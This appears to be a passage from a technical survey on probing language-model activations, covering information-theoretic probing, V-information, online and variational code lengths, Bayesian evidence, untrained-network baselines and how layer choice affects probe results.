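*Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how activations are organised without using a held-out test. It finds the smallest number of dimensions in which randomly projected activations remain linearly separable under a given labelling. By Cover's count, 2,000 vectors with random labels need about 1,000 dimensions, so a much smaller number means that the activations are organised by label. This measure has no regularisation to tune, but it describes only the examples in the sample, which the experimenter chooses.

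### The argument that a representation holds everything

Perhaps the distinction between what the model represents and what the probe learns is itself a mistake. That is the position of Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between a label *T* and a representation *R*,

I(*T*; *R*) = H(*T*) − H(*T* | *R*).

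H(*T*) is the uncertainty about the label, measured in bits, and H(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty left once *R* is known. Nobody can compute the second term directly, but the expected cross-entropy of any probe is at least as large. Subtracting a probe's cross-entropy from H(*T*) therefore gives a lower bound on the information *R* carries about *T*, and the probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the tightest bound. On this view, researchers should use the best probe available, however complex, because learning the task and finding the information are the same thing.

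Pimentel and colleagues then prove that one can learn almost nothing about a representation from this quantity. By the data processing inequality, I(*T*; *R*) is at most I(*T*; *S*), where *S* is the sentence. If no two sentences produce the same activations, the inequality also holds in reverse, so the two are equal. This condition is mild because there are only countably many sentences and uncountably many possible vectors, so two sentences are extremely unlikely to share exactly the same vector, at least if one ignores rounding.

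The proof applies to any network that gives different inputs different representations, even an untrained one. So the presence of the information is almost no evidence of what a model learned in pretraining.

Their own experiments show how far a practical estimate can be from the true quantity. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context, on parts of speech in eleven languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 deep probes and kept the best. In theory BERT cannot do worse, because its activations also identify the word. But its estimate was higher in only five of the eleven languages, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower. They attribute the negative differences to the difficulty of learning the relevant functions from a finite training set. The estimates from even their best probes therefore depended partly on how easy the information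 was to learn.

### Simple probes or the best probe

There are still good reasons to try a strong probe. Pimentel and colleagues question penalising memorisation, since people have to memorise vocabulary to know a language. They also point out that a weak probe makes more mistakes, which an experimenter may blame on the model. When a linear probe finds a difference between two layers and a stronger probe does not, they conclude that both layers contain the information and that it is perhaps just more accessible in one of them.

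But accessibility is what matters when choosing a training target. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use coded messages to make the same point that Alain and Bengio made with the lion. The coded messages have as much mutual information with the enemy's plans as the plain text, but are far less useful. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accept Pimentel and colleagues' proof and conclude that mutual information is the wrong goal.

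The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Pimentel and colleagues end by recommending that researchers study ease of extraction, which they consider important but hard to define. Belinkov describes a compromise in which researchers report accuracy across probes of increasing complexity, so that readers can see how much added complexity each gain in accuracy requires.

If a large probe trained on plenty of data predicts a training target barely better than guessing, a developer has good reason to expect trouble with fine-tuning on similar data. The probe's success is weaker evidence that fine-tuning will work, because fine-tuning may have less data and be less able to use it.

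### Usable information

Xu and colleagues adapt mutual information by limiting the functions that may do the predicting. Call the permitted set of functions V, for example all linear classifiers followed by a softmax. The V-entropy of a label *Y* given *X* is the lowest expected loss that any function in V can reach:

H_V(*Y* | *X*) = inf over *f* in V of E[−log *f*[*X*](*Y*)].

H_V(*Y*) is the same quantity when the functions do not see *X*. The V-information is the difference,

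I_V(*X* → *Y*) = H_V(*Y*) − H_V(*Y* | *X*).

The definition also requires that V contain functions that ignore their input, so seeing *X* can never make the best prediction worse. If V contains all functions, V-information is ordinary mutual information.

Suppose an activation consists of two random bits, and the label is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The mutual information between the activation and the label is one bit, but the V-information for linear classifiers is zero, because the best a linear classifier can do is give each label a probability of one half. If a later layer computes the label and stores it as a third number, the V-information rises to one bit. V-information can therefore grow from layer to layer even though no new information enters the network.

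The definition assumes that we can find the best function in V, however many examples that takes. With a finite sample, we face Cover's problem again. If the size of its weights is unlimited, a linear probe can bring its training loss arbitrarily close to zero on 2,000 randomly labeled examples in 4,096 dimensions, so we would estimate nearly one bit of V-information from the training data even though the labels are pure noise. Xu and colleagues prove bounds on the estimation error that depend on how flexible V is. For linear predictors of numerical labels, with a cap on the size of the weights, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*.

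The experimenter still chooses V. Hewitt and colleagues treat that choice as a hypothesis about how the model encodes the property, and expect its justification to come from outside the theory. They also note that V-information does not measure how many examples a probe needs, so two concepts can have equal V-information even if a probe needs a thousand times as many examples to learn one of them.

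### What the activations add to a baseline

Researchers often subtract a probe's score on a simple baseline, such as word vectors without context, from its score on the activations. This can mislead when the baseline and the activations contain different information. For example, a layer might encode part of speech only for ambiguous words, such as "love", which can be a noun or a verb. Such words are fairly rare, so the layer would score below the baseline and the difference would be negative, even though the layer encodes the part-of-speech information that depends on context.

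Conditional probing gives the baseline *B* to both probes. One probe gets *B* together with the activations, the other gets *B* together with zeros, and the difference in their performance estimates

I_V(*R* → *Y* | *B*) = H_V(*Y* | *B*) − H_V(*Y* | *B*, *R*).

In ELMo, ordinary subtraction gave 0.20 bits of coarse part-of-speech information for the first contextual layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the first layer's apparent advantage came from information that the word vectors already had. For sentiment, the choice of method made almost no difference.

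The same method could be useful for a sentence-level target such as harm. If *B* records the topic of each sentence, the result shows how much the activations help a linear probe predict harm beyond what topic alone provides. But the experimenter has to choose *B*, and if *B* leaves out an easy cue, such as sentence length, that cue's contribution will count toward the activations.

### Sending the labels block by block

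In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov measure the effort needed to reach a good score, which V-information leaves out. They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who both have the activations. Only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both use the same probe, and it gives the correct label a probability *p*, an efficient code for that label takes −log₂ *p* bits, so a good probe makes the message short. But Bob does not have the trained probe, so the message must also include the bits needed to get it to him.

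The *online code* does this without sending any weights:

1. Alice and Bob agree on a type of probe, its training procedure and its random seed.
2. Alice sends the first *t*₁ labels with no probe. With *K* possible labels, each costs log₂ *K* bits.
3. Both train the agreed probe on those labels. They follow the same procedure, so they get identical probes.
4. Alice uses that probe to send the next block of labels, as far as number *t*₂.
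5. Both train a new probe on all the labels sent so far, and they continue in the same way to the end of the data.

The total length is

L = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ Σⱼ log₂ *p*ᵢ(*y*ⱼ | *h*ⱼ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probe trained on the first *t*ᵢ labels and *j* runs over the labels in the next block. In the experiments, the first block was 0.1% of the data and each later step roughly doubled the amount sent.

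Suppose we have 1,600 examples with two equally common labels, and two representations, A and B. After training on all 1,600 labels, probes on A and B both classify 95% of new examples correctly, with an average loss of 0.20 bits per label. But the two probes learned at different speeds.

| Labels sent | Labels used to train the probe | A: bits per label | A: cost | B: bits per label | B: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
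| 1–100 | 0 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.40 | 40 | 0.95 | 95 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.30 | 60 | 0.85 | 170 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.25 | 100 | 0.60 | 240 |
| 801–1,600 | 800 | 0.20 | 160 | 0.30 | 240 |
| Total | | | 460 | | 845 |

Without any probe, encoding the labels would take 1,600 bits. Both representations allow a shorter message, but B takes almost twice as many bits as A because its probe was still close to guessing after 200 labels. Encoding all the labels with the final probe would take 0.20 × 1,600 = 320 bits. The remaining 140 bits for A and 525 for B come from having to learn the rule.

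The online code also reveals the flexibility that Cover's theorem describes. A linear probe can fit 100 random labels perfectly in 4,096 dimensions, but it still has to predict the next 100. Confident wrong predictions lengthen the message, because each label to which the probe gave a probability of only 1% adds 6.6 bits. The message can then be longer than one sent without a probe.

Voita and Titov also use a *variational code*, which directly counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights. Alice and Bob agree on a prior distribution α for the weights, and training produces a narrower distribution β. The code length is KL(β ‖ α), which measures how much β differs from α, plus the expected number of bits needed to send the labels using weights drawn from β. Weights that don't need to be precise take few bits to send. Unlike the online code, the variational code requires a special kind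 of probe.

### Random tags and random networks

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Each cell below gives the result for the real tags, followed by the result for the random ones.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Online code (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
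| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but encoding the random tags took 75% more bits. The variational code removes units the probe doesn't need. On layer 1 of the pretrained model, it left 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers for the real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for the random tags. Code length also distinguished layers 1 and 2 more reliably than accuracy did, because which layer had the higher accuracy depended on the random seed.

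They report that code length needs no search for suitable probe settings. This holds for telling real tags from random ones, since the real tags had the shorter code in all ten settings they tried, but the size of the difference depended on the settings. On layer 1, shrinking the hidden layers from 1,000 units to 50 barely changed the online code for the real tags, from 96,000 to 93,000 bits, but lengthened it for the random tags from 515,000 to 781,000. All ten settings used hidden layers, so the experiment doesn't show directly how a linear probe would behave.

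Random tags can also compress well if words recur. On layer 1, the online code for them was only about a tenth as long as a code that uses no probe. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), which applies an online code to a time-series forecasting model, uses the standard that a selective probe should achieve no compression on the control task. That standard is too strict for controls in which words recur. It is fairer to compare the code length for the real task with the code length for the control task.

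In a second test, Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random ones. On the first contextual layer, part-of-speech accuracy was 97.8% for the trained network and 95.7% for the random one, a difference of only 2.1 points. The online code was 192,000 bits for the trained network and 294,000 bits for the random one, which is about 53% longer. On the task of identifying phrase types, the random network's code was almost twice as long as the trained network's.

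Their results include an exception, on the task of deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing. On the second layer, the variational code was slightly shorter for the random network (54,300 bits, against 56,800 for the trained one), while the online code was shorter for the trained network (55,000 bits against 65,000). The two codes usually agree, but a small difference in one of them is weak evidence that training helped.

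### Learning curves and the amount of data

The online code adds up the loss at many training sizes, so it is closely related to the area under a learning curve. A learning curve can show the differences that Hewitt and Liang revealed by shrinking the training set, without the need to choose a single reduced size.

One can also fix the loss and count the examples needed to reach it, rather than fix the number of examples and measure the loss. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) defines the ε sample complexity as the smallest number of examples with which the expected loss is at most ε. The smallest training size in the worked example that brings the loss down to 0.30 bits is 200 for A and 800 for B. For 0.20 bits, the sizes are 800 and 1,600. A therefore needs a quarter of B's data at the first threshold and half at the second, so the comparison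 depends on which loss the experimenter decides is good enough.

Code length depends on the size of the dataset in a similar way. Suppose B's loss instead falls to 0.10 bits once it has 1,600 labels, while A's stays at 0.20. From then on, B's code grows by 0.1 bits less per label than A's. B's code is 385 bits longer at that point, so the two are equal after another 3,850 labels, and B's is shorter in any larger dataset. If a developer plans to fine-tune on 500 examples, the first 500 labels are the relevant part of the curve, and a total over a million labels could rank the concepts wrongly.

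Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much of the online code's length comes from learning. They take the total length and subtract the number of bits needed to encode the labels with the final model, which they estimate from its loss on new data. In the worked example, this gives the 140 bits for A and the 525 for B. They developed the measure for fine-tuning a whole model, to help distinguish drawing out an ability the model already has from teaching it a new one.

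A low excess is ambiguous. The excess is near zero when the labels are random, because they take about one bit each to encode at both the start and the end of training, and also when the model predicts the labels well from the beginning. The final loss distinguishes the two cases. Donoway and colleagues also stress that the result depends on the training algorithm and the order of the examples, so comparisons should use the same order or average over several. An online code for a probe depends on these too, as well as on the experimenter's choice of probe type, regularisation and block size.

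### Bayesian evidence

Another way to charge for flexibility is to ask how probable the labels were before the probe had seen any of them. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, do this with the Bayesian evidence. They choose a type of probe and a prior distribution for its weights. The evidence is the probability of the whole set of labels, averaged over all the weights in the prior:

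p(labels | *R*, *P*) = ∫ p(labels | *w*, *R*) p(*w* | *P*) d*w*.

Here *P* is the type of probe together with its prior. A probe that is too simple gives the correct labels a low probability under any weights. A probe that is too flexible also gives them a low probability, because it spreads its probability over a huge number of labellings.

In an example of Cover's case, 2,000 activations have equal length and are all at right angles to one another, and the weights of a linear probe without a constant have independent Gaussian priors of the same width. The probe can fit any labelling of these activations perfectly. But each value *w·h* is independent of the others and equally likely to be positive or negative, so every labelling has evidence 2^−2000, or 2,000 bits, the same as without a probe.

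If all the positive examples share one activation vector and all the negative ones have its opposite, then with a wide enough prior, about half of all weight vectors predict every label correctly with high confidence. The evidence is then about one half, so the entire set of labels can be encoded in roughly one bit. The two cases use the same form of probe and differ only in how the activations are organised.

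The evidence is the probability of the whole sequence of labels, which equals the product of each label's probability given the labels before it. Its negative logarithm is therefore the length of an online code with one label per block, where the probe averages over possible weights instead of using a single set.

Immer and colleagues computed the evidence for linear probes and probes with one or two hidden layers on 28 tasks. For each representation, they kept the probe with the highest evidence. In most tasks about words and grammatical links, the best probe for an informative representation was nonlinear. Linear probes were best on two tasks about whole passages, but there the evidence was barely higher than for random vectors, so the probes were probably predicting the more common answer.

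Linear probes can also be too flexible. When Immer and colleagues used weak regularisation on German parts of speech, a linear probe on BERT fitted the training data much better than the test data, and its evidence fell. When they let each weight have its own regularisation strength, the procedure pushed many weights to nearly zero. This fits Hewitt and Liang's finding that a linear probe needs only a small part of its capacity to predict the real tags.

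Random representations never had higher evidence than pretrained ones in these experiments. This result is weaker than it sounds because Immer and colleagues drew a new random vector for each example, so the vectors contained no information about the text. Voita and Titov's random version of ELMo, which kept the trained word vectors, was a much harder baseline.

Even when the probe is chosen by its evidence, the experimenter must still choose the candidate probes and their priors. Immer and colleagues adjusted the strength of regularisation automatically, but they had to decide on Gaussian-style weight decay, tanh units and hidden layers of 100 units. The selected probe may also be unlike fine-tuning. If a concept has high evidence only with a two-layer probe, it may be much harder to learn with a linear output trained on the same activations.

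## Probes on untrained networks and on raw inputs

Suppose we take a pretrained language model and a copy of the same architecture whose weights are still random. The copy has never seen any text, so running the same probe on both should reveal how much of the accuracy comes from pretraining:

pretraining gain = score on the pretrained model − score on the random copy.

The score on the random copy is the untrained baseline. If a probe for harm scores 94% on the pretrained model and 90% on the random copy, researchers using this baseline attribute the four-point difference to pretraining. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) puts the probe's score on a scale where 0 is the random network's score and 1 is the score after fine-tuning the whole model. Researchers often add a raw-input baseline by fitting a classifier to simple features of the input, such as word counts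 or sentence length, without a network.

The baseline matters because random networks often score far above chance.

### Why random networks score well

A random network gives each token a fixed vector, and its later layers scramble these vectors without erasing the information about the input. If a probe can identify a word from this information, it can learn a label for it, as in a control task. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports detection scores for features in the raw activation dimensions of three recent language models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The trained models scored between 0.76 and 0.84, and random copies scored between 0.60 and 0.68. The paper attributes the random copies' above-chance scores to similarities between the input vectors, which survive random projection.

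Random networks can also make new functions of the input linearly readable. The exclusive-or of two bits, *x*₁ and *x*₂, is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and no linear probe can read it from the bits alone. If the probe's score is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*, its scores for the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b*, and so do its scores for (1, 0) and (0, 1). The scores in one pair therefore cannot both be positive while those in the other pair are both negative.

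Now add a third number to the activation, from a unit with arbitrary weights: *u* = max(0, 0.7*x*₁ + 0.9*x*₂ − 0.8).

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Exclusive-or | *u* | Probe score: *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*u* − 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

The score is now positive exactly when the exclusive-or is 1, although nobody trained the unit for this. Almost any unit of this form would work, as long as it is active for some of the four inputs and inactive for others. Such a unit makes all 16 possible labellings of the four inputs linearly separable, so the probe's success is no evidence that the network computes anything specific to exclusive-or.

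The reservoir effect is named after reservoir computing, in which engineers feed a signal into a fixed random network, the reservoir, and train only a simple readout. A linear probe on an untrained network has the same setup. Neuroscientists rely on the same principle when they decode brain activity. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* describes an experiment in which the direction of a reward was the exclusive-or of two cues. A linear decoder can read that direction from cells that combine the cues nonlinearly, but not from cells that each respond to one cue.

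The effect is limited, because a probe needs about 2^*n* dimensions to fit every labelling of the 2^*n* possible inputs of *n* bits. An activation with 4,096 numbers is therefore enough for 12 bits, and a sentence contains far more. A random network mostly makes the simpler functions of its input available to a linear probe. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) states this as a theorem about sufficiently smooth functions and very wide random networks. The paper also reports a simulation that turned two hidden numbers into 256 random cosine waves and passed the waves through a random network. A linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide.

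A fair comparison therefore requires representations of the same width. *No Training Required* (Wieting and Kiela, 2019) compared random sentence encoders, built on pretrained word vectors, with two trained encoders on ten tasks. On average, the best random encoder was 1.7 points behind InferSent and 0.4 points ahead of SkipThought, which had taken about a month to train but used older word vectors. On classifying questions by type, pooling the 300-dimensional word vectors gave 81.5% accuracy. A random projection to 4,096 dimensions raised this to 88.8%, close to InferSent's 90.8%. Against the 300-dimensional baseline, InferSent's training would have seemed to add about nine points instead of two.

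### The gap opens when the probe has less data

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, showed early on how strong an untrained baseline can be. They compared recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word, after training on different tasks, including language modelling and autoencoding, in which the network only has to reproduce its input. They also included a network with random weights.

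They probed each network for parts of speech and for supertags, a set of 1,327 much finer grammatical categories. Their probes had a hidden layer of 1,000 units, so they could memorise more than a linear probe. The table gives accuracy on the first recurrent layer for probes trained on all the labelled sentences, a tenth of them, or a hundredth (a few hundred sentences). The last row for each task gives the accuracy of assigning every word its most common tag.

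| Task and representation | All data | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, language model | 96.7 | 96.0 | 94.8 |
| Parts of speech, random weights | 93.7 | 90.5 | 74.5 |
| Parts of speech, autoencoder | 91.8 | 88.9 | 80.1 |
| Parts of speech, most common tag | 89.9 | 88.6 | 81.8 |
| Supertags, language model | 93.0 | 90.1 | 83.9 |
| Supertags, random weights | 85.4 | 77.0 | 60.9 |
| Supertags, autoencoder | 83.2 | 77.3 | 66.8 |
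| Supertags, most common tag | 71.6 | 68.3 | 62.3 |

When the probe has all the labels, language modelling seems to add only three points over the random network for parts of speech. With 1% of the labels it adds twenty, and the random network falls below the lookup table. The autoencoder trails the random network by about two points with all the labels but leads by almost six with 1% of them, so the full-data comparison alone would make autoencoding look worse than no training. The low-data comparison is usually the relevant one for a training target.

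Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes on the random network were recognising each word and its neighbours, then memorising which tag went with which combination. That works when the probe has seen many combinations. To check, they trained probes to name a neighbouring word from a single activation. Probes on the random networks did this better than probes on any trained network. Memorisation alone therefore can't easily explain why probes on the trained networks tagged words more accurately.

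### Testing against many random networks

A single random copy might score unusually high or low by luck, so Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, propose comparing the pretrained model with many random copies. Their title refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Using standard analyses, the neuroscientists found regions of its brain that predicted social emotions. Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers find similarly spurious results in random networks, and that they too should test their findings against an explicit null hypothesis.

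The test is simple. Compute the probe's score *T* on the pretrained model, randomise the weights *B* times, and fit a new probe each time. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least *T*) / (*B* + 1).

If three of 100 random networks match the pretrained model, p = 4/101, or about 0.04. The test is valid for any number of random networks *B*, but the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*B* + 1), so a p-value below 0.05 requires at least 20 networks.

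They applied it with *B* = 100 to three probes:

- **Sentiment in BERT.** They averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 sentences from film reviews and trained a linear probe at each layer to tell positive from negative. Every pretrained layer beat guessing by a wide margin. None was statistically distinguishable from the random networks, although the later layers were moving in that direction.
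- **Parts of speech in BERT.** With 500 sentences, only the middle layers beat the random networks.
- **Location in Pythia-160m.** Gurnee and Tegmark had reported in 2024 that language models represent space and time. Méloux and colleagues repeated part of that work, predicting the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Here they randomised the transformer layers but kept the pretrained token embeddings (the vectors that the model assigns to tokens before its first layer).

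For location, the score was *R*², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe accounts for. The probe scored about 0.45 on the embeddings alone, roughly 100 standard deviations above guessing, and about 0.38 after the embeddings passed through random layers. The pretrained model's final layers beat the random ones by about 25 standard deviations, but Méloux and colleagues describe the improvement in the probe's score as slight. The standard deviation here is the spread among random networks, which can be very small, so a small improvement can equal many standard deviations.

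The sentiment result shows that this probe's accuracy is poor evidence for anything BERT learned. Words such as "awful" and "wonderful" are enough to classify many reviews, and the average of a random network's activations still preserves information about those words. A probe can learn their sentiment from a thousand labelled sentences. The result does not show that BERT fails to represent sentiment. Méloux and colleagues make the same point about parts of speech, noting that the layers that fail the test still contain the information, since much of it is already available from the embeddings.

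A target concept that fails such a test may still be easy to train. But fine-tuning may also rely on surface vocabulary, and the trained model would then miss a harmful request phrased politely.

### Two properties of a technical drawing

Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, show that two probe scores that look equally good can compare very differently with these baselines. They gave language models text descriptions of engineering sketches, which listed the shapes and their numerical parameters but not the constraints, and probed for two properties. The local property is the relation between a pair of shapes, with eight options including parallel, tangent and no constraint. The global property is whether the whole sketch has too few constraints, too many, or exactly enough to fix its shape.

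The study tested eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, each alongside a copy with random weights. Scores are given as macro-F1, the average across classes of a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A perfect score is 1.

| Input to the classifier | Local relation | Global status |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| Number of shapes only | – | 0.419 |
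| Raw parameters, linear classifier | 0.372 | 0.384 |
| Raw parameters, multilayer network | 0.560 | 0.612 |
| Raw parameters, boosted trees | 0.697 | 0.695 |
| Random copies, linear probe | 0.475–0.546 | 0.676–0.690 |
| Pretrained models, linear probe | 0.678–0.720 | 0.718–0.739 |

Pretraining adds between 0.174 and 0.220 to the probe score for the local relation but only 0.041 to 0.051 for the global status, even though the pretrained models score slightly higher on the global status. Probes on the random copies already reach most of that higher score. The random copies also do far better than a linear classifier on the raw parameters, especially for the global status, as expected from the reservoir effect.

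The control with shuffled labels would not have revealed any of this. Liang and colleagues report selectivity between 0.558 and 0.597 for the local relation, but they shuffled the labels item by item, so those figures are just the probe's accuracy above chance.

The boosted trees, a strong nonlinear method that combines many small decision trees, match the pretrained models on the local relation without using a language model. So the relation is fully present in the input, and pretraining has made it easier to read. This helps when labels are scarce. With 400 labelled pairs, linear probes on three of the pretrained models scored between 0.611 and 0.627, while the trees reached at most 0.484. Liang and colleagues do not give the random copies' scores at this size, so it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from pretraining.

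Part of the local gain also depends on the order in which the description lists the shapes. Shuffling that order lowered the pretrained scores by 0.107 to 0.129, but they were still 0.059 to 0.100 above those of the random copies, which had the original order.

Each model had only one random copy, so the test that Méloux and colleagues propose could never give a p-value below one half for a single model. The agreement between models is more convincing. If pretraining made no difference, there would be a 1 in 256 chance that all eight comparisons favoured the pretrained model.

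Probes could read the local relation, but the models did poorly when prompted for it. Liang and colleagues had each model complete the line "Constraint(E1,E2) =" and took the option whose first token it rated most probable. The models scored between 0.028 and 0.344 on the same pairs for which the probes scored between 0.683 and 0.725. Mistral-7B answered "coincident" 99.8% of the time. Correcting for each model's general preference for certain answers improved the scores, but the best was only 0.380.

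Fine-tuning on 400 labelled pairs closed most of the gap. Three of the models rose from 0.089–0.141 to 0.637–0.699 with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the frozen weights. Liang and colleagues did not fine-tune the models on the global status, so this result is encouraging but does not test whether a readable concept is a natural training target. If pretraining gain predicts how well fine-tuning works, fine-tuning on the global status should benefit less from starting with a pretrained model instead of a random one.

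### What the subtraction misses

A random network is only one possible null hypothesis. Méloux and colleagues list others, including networks with only some layers randomised, partly trained checkpoints and random rotations of the activations, and stress that each suits a different question. A rotation can only test claims about individual units. It is useless for judging a linear probe's accuracy, because the probe can rotate its weights to match and get the same score. If *Q* is the rotation, then (*Qw*)·(*Qh*) = *w·h*.

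Comparing a pretrained network with a partly randomised one measures only the effect of pretraining on the randomised layers. In the location experiment, the random networks kept the pretrained embeddings, which accounted for most of the probe's success, so the comparison excludes the embeddings' contribution. This is the right choice for finding out what the later layers compute. A developer about to fine-tune the whole model should randomise the embeddings too, because they are part of what pretraining supplied.

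The baseline also depends on how the experimenter fits the probe. Kutluozen and colleagues probed DINOv3, a pretrained vision model, for the positions of people and animals in computer-drawn scenes. With a fixed penalty on large weights, the probe reached an average *R*² of 0.88 on the pretrained model and 0.33 on a random copy. When they chose the penalty by cross-validation, the random copy's score doubled to 0.66. The random features vary less, so a probe needs larger weights to use them, and the fixed penalty had kept those weights too small. Experimenters therefore have to tune the penalty separately for each network.

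Even after that correction, the scores understate how differently the two networks are organised. The pretrained model's score was about 1.4 times the random copy's, but when Kutluozen and colleagues reversed the prediction, the positions accounted for 18% of the variation in the pretrained model's activations and 2% in the random copy's. This could matter for training, because gradient descent on a linear output learns fastest along the directions in which the activations vary most. A concept that accounts for a tiny share of the variation may be slow to learn even if a fully fitted probe predicts it perfectly.

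However, the reverse measure cannot replace the probe. On two other sets of images, the pretrained model had better probe scores than the random copy, but a smaller share of the variation in its activations was explained. The random copies' activations varied along only a few directions on those images, which makes it easier to explain a large share of the variation. Within the DINOv3 family, the larger models had better probe scores but smaller shares explained.

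A probe can also use different information on a pretrained network than on an untrained one, even when the gain in accuracy is small. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's second contextual layer with an untrained network that received the same word vectors. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 96.6% on ELMo and 96.3% on the untrained network. On random tags, which a probe can learn only by recognising words, it scored about 65% on ELMo and 76% on the untrained network. Word identity was harder to read from ELMo, yet the part-of-speech probe did just as well on ELMo, so it was probably relying on something that the untrained network lacks. The 0.3-point gain alone would suggest that the layer had learned almost nothing about grammar.

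Ordinary test data can nearly hide such a difference. Suppose one probe looks up words and another detects the grammatical category from context, and they are equally accurate on words from the training set. On new words, the first is right half the time and the second 95% of the time. Their overall scores differ by only 1.35 points if 3% of the test words are new, but by 18 points if 40% are new, as might happen when a system is used on text about an unfamiliar subject.

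## How the choice of layer changes the answer

The layer a probe reads also affects how much it can gain from recognising words. A model with 32 layers produces 32 representations of every input, plus the embeddings that enter the first layer. Many experimenters probe all of them and report the best score, which is biased upwards. Differences in accuracy between layers are also easy to misinterpret.

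### What is readable at which depth

Word identity is easiest to read near the input. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) probed 25 language models for a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") and for its inflection, such as past tense or plural. In English, linear probes for the dictionary form were 80% to 100% accurate in the earliest layers and got worse with depth. In Turkish, their accuracy fell from 95% to 25%. Inflection stayed readable at every depth, with accuracies near 90% or above in English. One explanation is that models keep grammatical features that are useful for predicting text and gradually discard the exact word. But there are far more dictionary forms than inflections, which makes the dictionary form harder to predict, and Li and Subramani accept that this could explain part of the difference.

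The decline is not always steady. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, token identity was hardest to recover around the middle of the network, became easier to recover later, and faded near the end. Performance on several tasks that depend on meaning, such as classification and retrieval, also dipped in the middle and usually peaked in the last few layers, though not always in the very last one.

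Late layers also contain features of the upcoming output, because the model computes its next-token probabilities from the final activations. According to *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), early layers favour common tokens, and later layers replace them with tokens that fit the context.

In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) probed 16 models for facts about spelling, such as a word's last letter. When the sentence contained no question, probes could read the letter from the word's own tokens. When the prompt included a question about the letter, a further signal appeared in the second half of the network, at the position where the model had to answer. This signal was stronger in larger models. In the smallest model, the answer position was less informative than the word itself, while in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 it was more informative.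 A late-layer probe's accuracy may therefore depend on the prompt as well as on what the model stores about the word.

More abstract concepts have no standard depth. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) looked for the layer where a probe's raw score, *w·h*, rises most steeply. For toxicity, this was layer 22 in Gemma-2-2B and layer 14 in Llama-3.2-1B. For truthfulness, it was layer 14 in Gemma and layer 1 in Llama. The raw score also rises when the activations get larger, so these layers only roughly indicate where the concept becomes readable. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) found that the last layer was never the best for detecting social bias in GPT-2 Small and BERT when the task was hard enough for layers to differ. In five of eight cases, the best was layer 1 or 2, probably because particular words revealed the bias.

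### Two rankings of ELMo's layers

Earlier researchers had found that part-of-speech probes were more accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer than on its second. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with their random-tag control, alongside the untrained network described earlier. These are the results for a linear probe, in per cent for the tags and in points for selectivity:

| Representation | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
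|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

ELMo's first layer beats the second by 0.6 points on accuracy but trails it by 5.4 points on selectivity. Hewitt and Liang explain this by word identity, since knowing a word makes its part of speech much easier to predict. The first layer is closer to the word vectors, so a probe can recognise words more easily there and learn their usual tags. Words are harder to recognise from the second layer, yet the probe does almost as well, which suggests that it relies more on grammatical information that ELMo has drawn from the context.

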